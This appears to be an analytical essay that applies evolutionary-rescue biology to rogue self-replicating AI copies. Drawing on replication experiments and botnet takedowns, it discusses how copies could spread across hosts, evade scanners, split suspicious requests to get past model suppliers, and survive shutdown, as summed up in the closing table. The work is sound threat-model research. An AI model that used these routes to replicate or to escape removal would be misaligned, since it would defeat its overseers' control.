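Dividing the population helps it survive a dose that would kill it undivided, but harms it at a milder dose. At the milder dose of 15 micrograms per millilitre, the undivided population has enough cells to clear the drug. After division, the compartments with fewer cells no longer benefit from the cells in the fuller ones.

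These percentages include only the random variation in how many cells each compartment receives. In further simulations, Verdon and colleagues also made births and deaths random. Random births and deaths improved the survival of divided populations about as much as random filling did, and the two together had the largest effect.

The surviving cells were simply in crowded compartments. This is not evolutionary rescue, because all the cells are genetically identical and make the enzyme from the start, and the model has no mutations. The benefit depends on both cells and drug staying in their compartments, because free movement would even out the differences in density. The prediction is theoretical, and the model becomes unrealistic when compartments are so small that a single cell counts as a dense population.

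The benefit is specific to defence against a poison. When Verdon and colleagues modelled enzymes that release food instead, a divided population started growing sooner, but the population grew even when undivided.

### Reaching adaptations that need two mutations

A population may need two mutations to adapt, the first of which has no benefit on its own. Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height represents fitness. To reach a higher peak, the population has to cross a fitness valley if the first mutation is harmful, or a plateau if it is neutral.

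An undivided population can cross in two ways. In a small population, the first mutation can take over by chance, and the second can then arise in any of its carriers. In a large population, the first mutation rarely takes over, but a few carriers are often present, and the second mutation may arise in one of them before their line dies out. Biologists call this second route tunnelling.

*Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2013) calculates when dividing a population helps it cross a fitness valley faster. In the model, identical patches of constant size exchange individuals at random, and each patch can cross the valley independently. With seven patches, the fastest crosses in about a seventh of the average time for a single patch, and migrants then carry the successful combination of mutations to the others.

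Dividing a population speeds up crossing only if the patches are small enough for the first mutation to take over by chance. If the patches cross by tunnelling, the rate is proportional to the number of individuals, so seven small patches together cross no faster than one population seven times the size of a patch.

The migration rate also has to be intermediate. If migration is too fast, immigrants of the original type replace carriers of the first mutation in a patch before the second mutation arises. If it is too slow, the successful combination takes a long time to reach the other patches.

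In Bitbol and Schwab's simulated example with seven patches, the average crossing times were:

| Population | Average time to cross the valley |
|---|---|
| One isolated patch | 3.28 million time units |
| Undivided population of the same total size as the seven patches | 1.74 million |
| Seven patches at the best migration rate | 0.50 million |

The divided population crossed about 3.5 times as fast as the undivided one. According to the theory, the best migration rates were between about 0.06 and 21 times the mutation rate. Mutations are rare, so even the upper end of that range means very little movement. Migration rates outside the range also helped, but less.

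More patches can further speed up crossing, but they also narrow the range of suitable migration rates, because the successful combination must spread to more patches. In the simulations, dividing the population further eventually brought no further improvement.

Even a large speed-up may be useless to a population in immediate danger. Bitbol and Schwab consider 100 patches of 50,000 *Escherichia coli* bacteria, with a neutral first mutation and a second that gives a 1% advantage. Splitting the population into patches reduces the time to cross the valley from 2.4 billion cell divisions to 130 million. At one cell division an hour, that is still about 15,000 years. Such a slow crossing could help with rescue only if it happened before conditions became lethal.

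### The tortoise and the hare

*A tortoise–hare pattern seen in adapting structured and unstructured populations* (Nahum, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues, 2015) looked for a similar effect in *E. coli*. The bacteria evolved in metapopulations with different amounts of movement between patches. When movement was restricted, average fitness rose more slowly at first but eventually exceeded the level in populations with more movement. The restricted populations also accumulated more mutations.

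In a well-mixed population, the first successful type can spread everywhere and displace types that might have led to better ones. Restricted movement slows that spread, so different combinations of mutations can arise in different patches. The best type can still take over later.

Nahum and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating populations on landscapes with different numbers of peaks. On landscapes with many peaks, restricted movement again slowed adaptation at first but led to higher fitness in the end. With only one peak, all populations climbed toward the same peak, so restricted movement only delayed adaptation. They concluded that the bacteria were evolving on a landscape with several peaks.

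The experiment supports the idea that isolation can improve adaptation in the long run, but it measured average fitness, not survival after a lethal change. Because isolated populations adapt more slowly at first, they might go extinct after such a change before they could benefit from isolation.

Studies of population size only partly support the idea that small patches search better. In simulations reported in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, medium-sized populations reached higher peaks than large ones on rugged landscapes, but not on smooth ones. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examined eight rugged landscapes based on experiments. Early adaptation generally improved with population size, and intermediate-sized populations did notably better than both smaller and larger ones on only two of the landscapes.

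*Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* reports an experiment in which, after 500 generations, adaptation varied more among 24 small *E. coli* populations (about 500,000 cells each) than among six large ones (about 25 million each). This variety helps if one success is enough or if migrants can spread the best result, but it also means that some patches adapt poorly. Bitbol and Schwab note that in experiments, some subdivided populations have adapted faster than undivided ones and others have not.

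### When slow migration eliminates resistance

Isolation can preserve a rare resistant type, but slow migration can help eliminate one. In *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments*, Hernández-Navarro, Distefano and colleagues (2026) model bacteria whose resistance also protects their neighbours. As in Verdon and colleagues' model, an enzyme breaks down the drug, but here only the resistant cells make the enzyme, and making it slows their growth.

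When a patch contains enough resistant cells, the sensitive cells are safe from the drug and grow faster than the resistant ones because they don't spend energy making the enzyme. When there are too few resistant cells, the drug slows the sensitive cells and the resistant ones regain the advantage. The number of resistant cells therefore settles near the threshold for protection, even if the patch has room for many more cells.

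This makes the resistant type vulnerable to sudden crashes. In one example, a patch has room for 400 cells in good conditions and 80 in bad ones, and the threshold is 40 resistant cells. If conditions worsen and four-fifths of the cells die regardless of type, about eight resistant cells remain on average, and chance events may then remove them. The danger is greatest when a crash would leave about one resistant cell or none.

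Although migrants can replace these losses, Hernández-Navarro and colleagues found that slow migration can eliminate resistance faster and more reliably than no migration.

The model's rules suggest a reason. In some isolated patches, the sensitive cells may die out by chance, leaving only resistant ones. The resistant cells can then fill the patch, so a crash is unlikely to remove them all. If a few sensitive cells arrive, they benefit from the enzyme, outgrow the resistant cells and reduce the number of resistant cells towards the threshold. The next crash can then eliminate the resistant type.

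In these simulations, the resistant type dies out but the bacterial population survives. The drug puts sensitive cells at a disadvantage when they compete with resistant ones, but it does not shrink a patch that contains only sensitive cells. The model has no mutations, so resistance cannot arise again once it has disappeared from every patch. If a lethal dose came later, the population would no longer have the resistant variant to rescue it.

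The result also depends on repeated crashes. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues note that in constant conditions, migration generally helps the two types coexist. They cite other simulations and experiments in which populations survived best at intermediate migration rates, because migrants recolonised patches that had died out.

### When cutting connections helps or harms

The effect of cutting connections depends largely on when it happens:

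| Timing of the cut | It can help if | It can harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Long before a lethal change | Small patches give a rare, cheap variant time to take over somewhere | Neighbours under milder stress would have supplied resistant migrants |
| While patches deteriorate one after another | Swamping prevents mutants from spreading | Failing patches need immigrants to keep them occupied or to bring in mutants |
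| When all patches deteriorate at once | Crowded patches can defend themselves better alone | One patch's resistant cells would have saved the others |
| After some patches have recovered | Movement would make the surviving populations crash together | The survivors need to recolonise empty patches |

The same population can benefit from isolation at one time and movement at another. In Fruet and colleagues' example, it would do best with almost complete isolation before the drug and freer movement afterwards. Permanent isolation could save one patch in ten and leave the other nine empty. Where local populations regularly die out, it would also prevent the recolonisation that a metapopulation needs for long-term survival in Levins's model.

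Small patches have another disadvantage, which is that harmful mutations can take over in them by chance, just as useful ones can. According to the formula for Fruet and colleagues' model, a mutation that slows division by 1% becomes fixed in a patch of 90 cells more than half as often as a neutral mutation does. In a mixed population of 900 cells, it almost never becomes fixed. Such a mutation leaves the patch worse off unless it also provides resistance to a future drug, in which case the patch may save the population.

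The small beetle populations described earlier, which adapted at first and then declined, probably suffered from this problem. Isolation may help such small populations only for a limited time.

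## What would count as a patch, a migrant and a variant among rogue AI copies

Models of evolutionary rescue describe individuals that reproduce, pass on their differences and live in separate places with some movement between them. Rogue AI copies could fit this description in several ways, and the biology leads to different predictions for each.

A working AI copy has several parts that can move and change separately, whereas a bacterium carries nearly everything its descendants inherit in a single cell. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and can take up anywhere from a few gigabytes to hundreds or more. The harness is the ordinary software that lets the model run commands and use tools. The prompt contains the copy's instructions, and the memory is usually text recording its earlier work.

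### The patch and how it deteriorates

An animal occupies one patch at a time. An AI copy runs on a machine, which may belong to a hosting company, which operates under some country's laws, and the copy may also depend on a model that another company supplies. Any of these could be the patch:

| Possible patch | How it could deteriorate | Could a changed copy survive there? |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | The owner scans it for intruders, or wipes it | Yes, if the scan misses it; no, if the owner wipes the machine |
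| Hosting provider | The provider screens its customers, or closes the copies' accounts | Yes, if it passes the screening; no, once the account is closed |
| Jurisdiction | New rules make local providers look for copies, or police seize machines | Yes, if the providers miss it; no, on a seized machine |
| Model supplier | The supplier blocks suspicious requests, or withdraws access | Yes, if its requests get through; after a withdrawal, only if it can run on another model |

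The number of patches depends on what we count as one. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that language models could copy themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next. According to a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, one chain of copies reached four computers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. That makes four patches if we count machines or countries, but one if we count models, because all four computers ran the same model. Police in Finland could have seized the computer there without affecting the other three, but an input that reliably made the model stop working would have been a common cause of failure for all four.

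The choice of patch also determines which model applies. If the patch is a machine with room for one copy, there is no local population to grow or shrink, and a copy can reproduce only by reaching another machine. Levins's model of occupied and empty patches suits that case. The model by Uecker and colleagues assumes many individuals in each patch, so it is better suited to a patch that is a hosting provider with thousands of copies on its servers.

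Nobody knows which kind of host rogue copies would use. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers who imagine a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people for computing credits. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes another possibility, a program that pays for commercial servers in Bitcoin and starts new instances of itself on them. Its patch is a paid account, which can fail because the money runs out or because the provider closes it.

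In the rescue models, the rescue mutant can still grow in a deteriorated patch, but losing a host is often different. No copy can run on a seized machine, however much it has changed, so a seizure destroys habitat and only copies elsewhere can survive. Scanning is more like an antibiotic, because it removes the copies it detects and may miss one that has changed.

Patching a security flaw may stop new copies from getting in without removing existing ones. In Levins's model, this lowers c, the rate at which populations establish new ones, whereas removing copies raises e, the rate at which populations die out.

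### What moves from host to host

A full copy, with its weights, harness and prompt, is the closest equivalent to a migrating animal. It can keep running after it arrives even if the original host disappears.

A copy can also move without its weights and use a model running elsewhere. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself between machines, and had a language model direct it. Most machines lack a GPU, the kind of processor the model needs, so copies on those machines send their requests to infected machines that have one. These copies resemble populations in a sink, but they stop working as soon as they can't reach a model, whereas a sink population without immigrants dwindles over generations.

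Sometimes a message moves between patches but no copy does. A copy of the worm that finds a password shares it with the others, which can use it immediately. A message adds no individuals, so it cannot provide demographic rescue, but it can spread a useful change among existing copies. Bacteria do something similar when they pass small rings of DNA to their neighbours.

When an animal emigrates, its old patch has one fewer animal, but an AI copy can send its files to another host and keep running on the first. The migration rate m therefore has no exact equivalent among AI copies. Sending a copy away reduces growth on the first host only if it takes up time or computing power that the sender would otherwise have used to multiply there.

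### From a threat model to tests

In 2023, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an AI agent would need to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and deal with new problems. A year later, METR published a post on how rogue copies might multiply. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, reproduces and summarises the post.

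METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers. It calculated that 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although it had expected money to be an obstacle. It also thought that agents could obtain GPUs without a legitimate business, and that authorities would struggle to find and shut down hidden clusters of them. METR based these conclusions on arguments about what capable agents could do, not on observations. Its researchers disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum abilities would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100s (powerful data-centre GPUs).

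METR's later work has focused on broader questions. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave a specific test threshold for rogue replication lower priority than general autonomy and the ability to adapt. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to assess the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the industry. METR has also studied whether AI systems could already start rogue deployments inside the companies that develop them, which 80,000 Hours covers in *Landmark new METR report*. In such a deployment, the first patch would be the developer's own computers.

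RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was an early attempt to measure the necessary abilities. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, acquiring a model's weights, copying onto new machines and staying there for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

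UK AISI explains that RepliBench tests the components separately, in a contained environment with simulated payment and cloud services. This design is better at ruling out a threat than at establishing one, because a model that fails an essential step cannot complete the whole process, but a model that passes every step may still be unable to combine them.

### Copying from start to finish

Palisade tested the full sequence by having agents break into a machine with a planted flaw, install a model there and start a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model that runs on a single data-centre GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 6–19%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Abilities had improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, managed only about 5%.

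Claude and GPT, however, installed Qwen's weights instead of their own, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains they cannot access. A line of copies that started with Opus 4.6 would continue as Qwen, with Qwen's lower success rate. The agents were also instructed to copy, so the experiment measured their ability to do so and didn't test whether they would choose to.

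The chain across four countries started from a single prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade stopped it after three rounds of copying, while the last copy was still working.

In a longer experiment, Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, and the longest lines of descent reached seven generations. Only 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, but other copies could try the same machine again later. Using purpose-built tools, the worm installed copies of itself on 88% of the machines it had broken into.

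Every machine in the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. The main experiment did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power, because all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs for reasoning. Guan and colleagues tested that separately, and copies set up both a model and a new replica in 22 of 32 attempts.

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether cheap household devices could serve as hosts. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test with eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, adds that it reached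 seven in the other trial and that it installed a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 copied a different model rather than itself, as Claude and GPT did in Palisade's tests.

GLM-5.2 is too large for household devices. Small models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence. Extrapolating from past progress, Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown a fully autonomous rogue system spreading across real household devices.

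### Weak targets, heavy files and slow hardware

Critics object that these environments were too easy. In comments reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of them to "soft jelly" and expected worse results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, wrote that Anthropic's test "was engineered to succeed." The target machines in that test required no password, and the researchers' own software started the agents.

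These objections limit how far the success rates apply to real networks, but the results are still useful. Planted flaws let researchers test the later steps of copying, such as getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. The rates apply only to machines with a flaw that an agent can find, and the experiments do not show how common those machines are or how often their owners would notice.

O'Reilly also argued that copying a large model would expose it, because sending 100 gigabytes to every new host creates conspicuous traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the adaptive worm as weaker evidence that a worm can operate covertly than that it can adapt, because Guan and colleagues deliberately did not make it stealthy.

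Smaller models create less traffic and can use cheaper machines, but they are less capable, and on cheap hardware they can still be extremely slow. Zhou and Freeman themselves, rather than an AI agent, split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, according to 华尔街见闻, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Two million such devices, roughly the number in a large existing network of hijacked devices, would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s, far below the 10,000 in METR's discussion.

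Copies also have to spread faster than people remove them. The experiments provide some evidence about Levins's colonization rate, c, but very little about his extinction rate, e. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number every few days. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), isolating infected networks cleared 92% of Mirai, an earlier worm on household devices, within 14 days. At a steady rate, that means removing about 16% of the remaining infections each day. Copies could outpace removal at that rate only if their number would otherwise double in less than about four days.

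This estimate assumes that internet providers can recognise the AI copies as easily as they recognise Mirai, and that the copies do not change in response. If a changed copy is harder to recognise, and its descendants inherit the change, the population could undergo something like evolutionary rescue.

### Differences that copies can inherit

A variant must differ from other copies in a way that its descendants inherit and that affects how well they survive or reproduce. Exact copying makes u zero in the formula for rescue by new mutation, so the chance of such rescue is zero however many copies there are. Exact copies could still survive by luck, by spreading quickly or by responding to the threat individually.

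Identical copies can also behave differently, because models usually generate their output partly at random. This is why a later copy of the worm could break into a machine where an earlier one had failed. But the successful copy had no inherited advantage, and its descendants would be no more likely to succeed at the next machine unless it passed on what it had learned.

The worm is "adaptive" mainly because each copy works out an attack to suit its target. It exploited three flaws that became public after its model was trained, using published information that the researchers made available. This is plasticity, which could make rogue copies hard to eliminate, but the models of evolutionary rescue do not describe it.

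Inherited changes could be in the weights, the harness, the prompt or the memory. Changing the weights requires further training, which usually takes much more computing power than running the model. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them. Each new copy would then start with the standard weights, without any changes its parent had made to them. Code and notes are much easier to change and pass on.

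These changes need not be random. A mutation in a bacterium arises whether or not it would be useful, but an AI agent can examine a failure and rewrite the code that caused it. The number of new variants would then depend on how much time copies spend solving problems as well as on how many copies there are. With a fixed mutation rate u, it would depend only on the number of copies.

### How much evidence there is of inheritance and selection

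There is much less evidence of inheritance among AI agents than of copying, and even less of selection. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code several times after failed attempts, though nobody had told it to. New copies install the worm's code, so they could inherit such changes. But the main results measure how far the worm spread, not whether altered versions spread further than unaltered ones.

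In one experiment with Dalek, a system for building software agents, a live AI model rewrote a missing component from its specification, and two later generations inherited the new version (*Dalek*, 2026). But the system does not choose what to change, and inheriting a repair does not mean that a better version outcompeted others.

The clearest sign of a useful inherited difference comes from Anthropic's experiments, in which small models left notes for later copies about what had worked and what had failed. Nolan reports that the models' success rate at setting up a model on a new machine rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. A copy has to complete this step to reproduce, so notes that improve the success rate count as a variant.

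The improvement could have happened without selection, because useful notes from every copy would help later generations even if every line survived. Selection would mean that lines with better notes left more descendants and so became more common. The reported success rates do not distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only the set-up step, not survival under a threat.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) describes mutation in a more biological sense. Each organism is a language model with about 1.2 million parameters, less than a twenty-thousandth as many as the Qwen model that did best in Palisade's tests. Its genome is a text that also works as a program. The program builds a trainer, which trains a new model on the genome. That model writes out the genome for the next generation, and any errors it makes are mutations. The surrounding software applies the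 same rules to every organism and never inspects a genome.

This design provides inheritance and random variation without anyone editing the genomes. It also implies some selection, because a genome with an error that stops the trainer from working leaves no descendants. The design does not by itself show that useful new variants spread. These organisms also live in a protected environment that supplies what they cannot make themselves, and they do not have to find hosts or avoid removal.

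Selection in software is possible in principle. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* cites Tierra, an earlier system in which small handwritten programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasitic programs appeared without anyone designing them. But copying introduced variation into Tierra's simple programs, whereas ordinary file copying reproduces an AI model exactly.

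Researchers could test for rescue among AI agents with a contained experiment modelled on the beetle experiment in which only some populations could adapt. They would let some lines of agents keep changes to their code and notes. In the other lines, they would restore the original versions every generation without changing the number of copies. They would then expose both groups to a scanner that recognised the original agents. If only the lines that kept their changes survived, that would show that survival depended on inherited changes. Tracking whether a rare altered version became common would show whether selection had contributed.

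## Whether spread across hosts and jurisdictions would help rogue AI copies adapt

Even if that experiment showed that AI agents can survive a scanner by adapting, it would not show that being spread over many hosts helps them do so. The argument that it does rests on five premises:

1. Hosts close, or start screening for copies, at different times.
2. Surviving copies can reach new hosts or return to old ones.
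3. Copies differ in ways that their descendants inherit.
4. A change that works on one host also works on others, at little cost.
5. No single action removes most of the copies.

The first two premises are enough for refilling. Suppose identical copies hold accounts at several hosting providers, and one provider finds its copies and closes their accounts. Copies at the other providers can later open new accounts at that provider, or try one they have not used before. In Levins's model, a population can last indefinitely in this way even if its members never change.

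Refilling stops working if every provider adopts a scanner that recognises the copies, because newcomers are then as easy to catch as the copies they replace. The population then survives only if the scanner misses a copy, its descendants inherit whatever hid it, and the same change hides them at other providers. Adaptation also requires staggered closures and other hosts the copies can move to. Removing every copy at once would prevent both refilling and adaptation.

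### Criminal networks that came back

Botnets are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. They are among the best-documented cases of unwanted software running in many countries while authorities try to remove it.

One of the largest, Emotet, infected computers through email attachments, and its operators then charged other criminals to install malware on them. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, stated in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) that Emotet used several hundred servers around the world, partly to make the network harder to take down. In late January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of these servers together. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet appears to have infected about 1.6 million computers since April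 2020.

Three months later, police uninstalled Emotet from all the infected computers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, dates the first signs of its return to 15 November. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, of the security company Check Point, found that its activity soon reached at least half of the January level. The new copies came from computers that already carried Trickbot, another botnet.

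Trickbot had also survived a takedown. In October 2020, security companies and telecom providers took down 94% of its core servers, but over the next 11 months Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries.

Lumma, a service that criminals rent to steal passwords and other data, recovered faster. In May 2025, a court order allowed Microsoft to seize or block about 2,300 internet domains that Lumma used. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports that the malware was found on more than 394,000 Windows computers in the preceding two months. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of accounts Lumma targeted returned to its usual level during June and July. That count covers only the security company's customers, so it may not reflect Lumma's total size.

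Authorities dismantled a fourth network, DanaBot, in the same month as Lumma. It was active again by November with rebuilt control servers, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

These networks are not a representative sample, because a botnet that returns attracts more attention than one that stays down. They show that a network can recover from a large international takedown, but not how often this happens.

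### Closing hosts one by one or all at once

In the model by Uecker and colleagues, movement between patches changes the chance of rescue only while some patches are healthy and others are failing. Authorities try to avoid that situation, though for other reasons. According to Eurojust, prosecutors and police from ten countries have worked together since 2022 to synchronise their actions against botnets and other malware.

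They can synchronise only the hosts they can reach. In the Emotet case, police took over the main servers in a single week, but the criminals had also misused many web servers belonging to other people to distribute the malware. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers, and authorities in more than 50 other countries, about compromised addresses on their networks. Each provider then had to deal with its own machines, presumably at its own pace.

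Borders do delay some actions. Lumma's main developer claimed that police could not confiscate his server because it was outside their jurisdiction. But he also claimed that they twice broke into it remotely and erased all its disks, including the backups. Trend Micro reports these claims without confirming them. If they are true, the border prevented police from seizing the server but not from erasing its data, so hosts in different jurisdictions can still fail together if the threat arrives over the internet.

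The effect of staggered timing also depends on whether hosts close or screen for rogue copies. A closure doesn't favour any variant unless some copies were better at avoiding it, whereas screening favours the copies it misses. If one provider starts screening months before the rest, those copies can multiply there and reach other providers before the old type disappears.

The police operations were mostly closures. Police seized servers, blocked domains and removed malware from computers, so the aftermath is much better evidence about refilling than about adaptation to screening.

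### Finding somewhere to go

Lumma's login pages show how quickly replacement can happen. The Justice Department seized two of them on 19 May 2025. The next day, Lumma's administrators told customers about three new ones, which the government seized on 21 May. In Levins's model, a single round of removals empties patches but does not change the rate at which the survivors refill them, so the network recovers unless removal continues.

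After the takedown, Lumma relied less on Cloudflare, an American company whose services had hidden the location of Lumma's servers, and more on data centres in Russia. Trend Micro suggests the operators were looking for providers less likely to respond to police requests.

Moving to safer hosts helps a network survive in the short term but may not help it adapt. In the simulations by Czuppon and colleagues, rescue was generally least likely when both the original type and the mutant preferred healthy patches. By analogy, if copies always fled to providers without screening, then until those providers ran out, the copies would have few chances to multiply where evading screening was an advantage. The analogy is loose, since an AI agent might study a provider's screening without moving there.

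Some AI agents could move much more easily than a model that carries its own weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers agents that run on OpenClaw, a free software framework. A language model elsewhere does the reasoning, while a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define each agent. To copy itself, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw, copies the files to it and starts the new instance. The post estimates that even with its history and notes, an agent would be less than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. O'Reilly's objection that copying a model creates conspicuous traffic therefore does not apply to these agents.

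It is less certain that an agent could pay for the server. Some companies offer free hosting, and an agent's owner may have left it a credit card number, but a growing population would eventually have to earn money. *Personality Self-Replicators* points to agents that take on small jobs, trade in prediction markets or issue cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though the post acknowledges that real earnings are hard to tell from hype. The post argues that such a population is feasible but does not report an actual one.

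### Who did the adapting

When Emotet returned, it used a newer method of encryption and sometimes disguised itself as an installer for ordinary Windows software. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* describes further changes in early 2022. For example, some samples wrote internet addresses in unusual number formats so that filters looking for the normal format would miss them.

Programmers wrote the changes into Emotet's new copies, whereas if a bacterium came back with new traits after antibiotics, we would suspect that the drug had favoured them. The changes also don't explain why Emotet returned. Trend Micro cites researchers who attribute the comeback largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that wanted its former partner back. These accounts don't show that Emotet needed its new encryption to return.

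If the uninstallation worked on every computer, no copies of Emotet were left in the botnet, and a wild species in that position would have been extinct. But Emotet's operators still had the program, and Trickbot gave them access to infected computers. They rebuilt the network and adapted the malware themselves. Selection among copies may have played no part in this recovery, or in those of Trickbot, Lumma and DanaBot, whose operators also rebuilt them.

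Lyngaas, a reporter for CyberScoop, quotes a former Dutch cybercrime investigator who considers arresting the main operators more important than seizing their infrastructure. Lumma's later history partly fits this view. Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in Lumma's activity after the May 2025 takedown, but activity fell markedly later that year after a campaign exposed its alleged core members. Many customers moved to rival services, though Trend Micro detected more Lumma activity again from the week of 20 October. Arrests do not always end a line of malware either. Trickbot shares much of its code with Dyre, an earlier program whose operators Russian authorities had arrested.

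Rogue AI copies would differ from these botnets because each copy might have some of the operators' skill. There would be no separate group of people to arrest, and a copy that met an obstacle could change its own code without waiting for a developer. But if all the running copies disappeared, no operators would be left to restart the population, unless a person chose to do it.

*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that the copies themselves would evolve. A mutation could be any edit to the text files that define an agent, including a line the agent adds to its own history. The post argues that such agents could change a great deal and still work, and that they could combine parts of different agents much more freely than animals can combine genes. Selection would then favour agents that were better at spreading, or more inclined to spread.

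This is a prediction. Existing experiments provide some evidence of useful inheritance among AI agents, but not of selection. The rescue models also assume random mutation, which does not describe agents that redesign themselves.

Intelligent redesign might produce less variety than it seems to. A thousand copies of one model that meet the same scanner could all find the same few ways around it, and their numbers would not protect them if the next scanner looks for those tricks. Copies on different hosts, with different tools and notes, might find a wider range of solutions, but nobody has measured whether they do.

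### Whether one change works everywhere

Suppose a copy does find a way past one provider's scanner. Under the condition s/z < rθ, a little migration is more likely to help if the change is only a slight disadvantage on unscreened hosts, gives a large advantage on screened ones and has a long time to spread before the next host starts screening.

Many software changes that help an agent on one host could do it very little harm on others. An agent that renames its files to evade a scanner probably runs just as well on a host without that scanner. Swamping would then be weak, because descendants that moved to unscreened hosts would be at no disadvantage there. Migration also need not slow growth on the screened host much, because the original copy keeps running there.

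Other changes have drawbacks. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that an agent might hide a suspicious request from a model supplier by breaking it into harmless-looking parts. The agent would then need more requests for the same work, which probably means more time and money even where nobody is screening. A change can also make some hosts unusable. Trend Micro saw signs that the new Emotet samples were intended only for 64-bit machines, which would rule out older 32-bit computers.

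Without measurements of how much these changes disadvantage AI agents, the condition gives only the direction of the effect. Changes that carry little disadvantage make swamping less likely, but they also weaken the case that spread helps. A change that carries no disadvantage can persist in a population before anyone introduces a scanner, as part of the standing variation. In the model by Uecker and colleagues, rescue from standing variation is usually most likely with no migration at all. Such changes therefore make rogue copies more likely to adapt, but make movement between hosts less likely to be the reason. Movement could still carry the change to more hosts and restore the population across its old range.

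The copies may also have little time to adapt. Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to double in number every few days. At that rate, if two providers introduced the same scanner a week apart, the copies would have only a few doublings in which to benefit from the delay.

The change must also work against other providers' defences. Renaming files, for example, is useless against a provider that looks at network traffic instead. If each provider screens differently, a variant that succeeds at one helps little at the next, and copies may have to adapt to each provider separately. If all providers buy the same scanner, unchanged copies would be in more danger, but a single change could get copies past every provider.

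### One update for 1.6 million computers

Having many hosts protects a population only if those hosts do not all depend on the same thing. Computers infected with the Emotet malware belonged to different people in different countries, but they all received instructions from the same network of servers. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdictions with their own file, which infected computers downloaded during an update that Emotet's programmers had already scheduled. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators.

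According to Eurojust, Emotet changed its code each time it ran, so its copies varied and were harder for antivirus programs to recognise. This variation did not protect copies that accepted the same update. Variation helps against a particular threat only if it affects how that threat works.

Police removed Qakbot, another botnet, in a similar way. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation to delete Qakbot's code from victims' computers, after it had infected more than 700,000 of them. But Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* lists Qakbot among the targets of a May 2025 operation against successors of malware that authorities had taken down earlier. A single operation can therefore reach most copies without permanently preventing their return.

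Counting infected machines can also overstate how many independent parts a network has. Ladutska and colleagues tracked 1,061 internet addresses behind Trickbot's campaigns, and eight of them appeared in as many as 61 campaigns. Those eight had been in use for at least five months, so sharing them was evidently convenient, but losing a few machines could have disrupted many campaigns at once.

Rogue AI copies could have several dependencies in common. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses four main ways to shut down agents of the OpenClaw kind, and each has a possible escape:

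| What copies depend on | How people could shut them down | What could let some survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Providers shut down the servers | Hidden servers, or software that spreads the work over many machines |
| Models | Suppliers refuse the agents' requests | Another supplier, or an open model |
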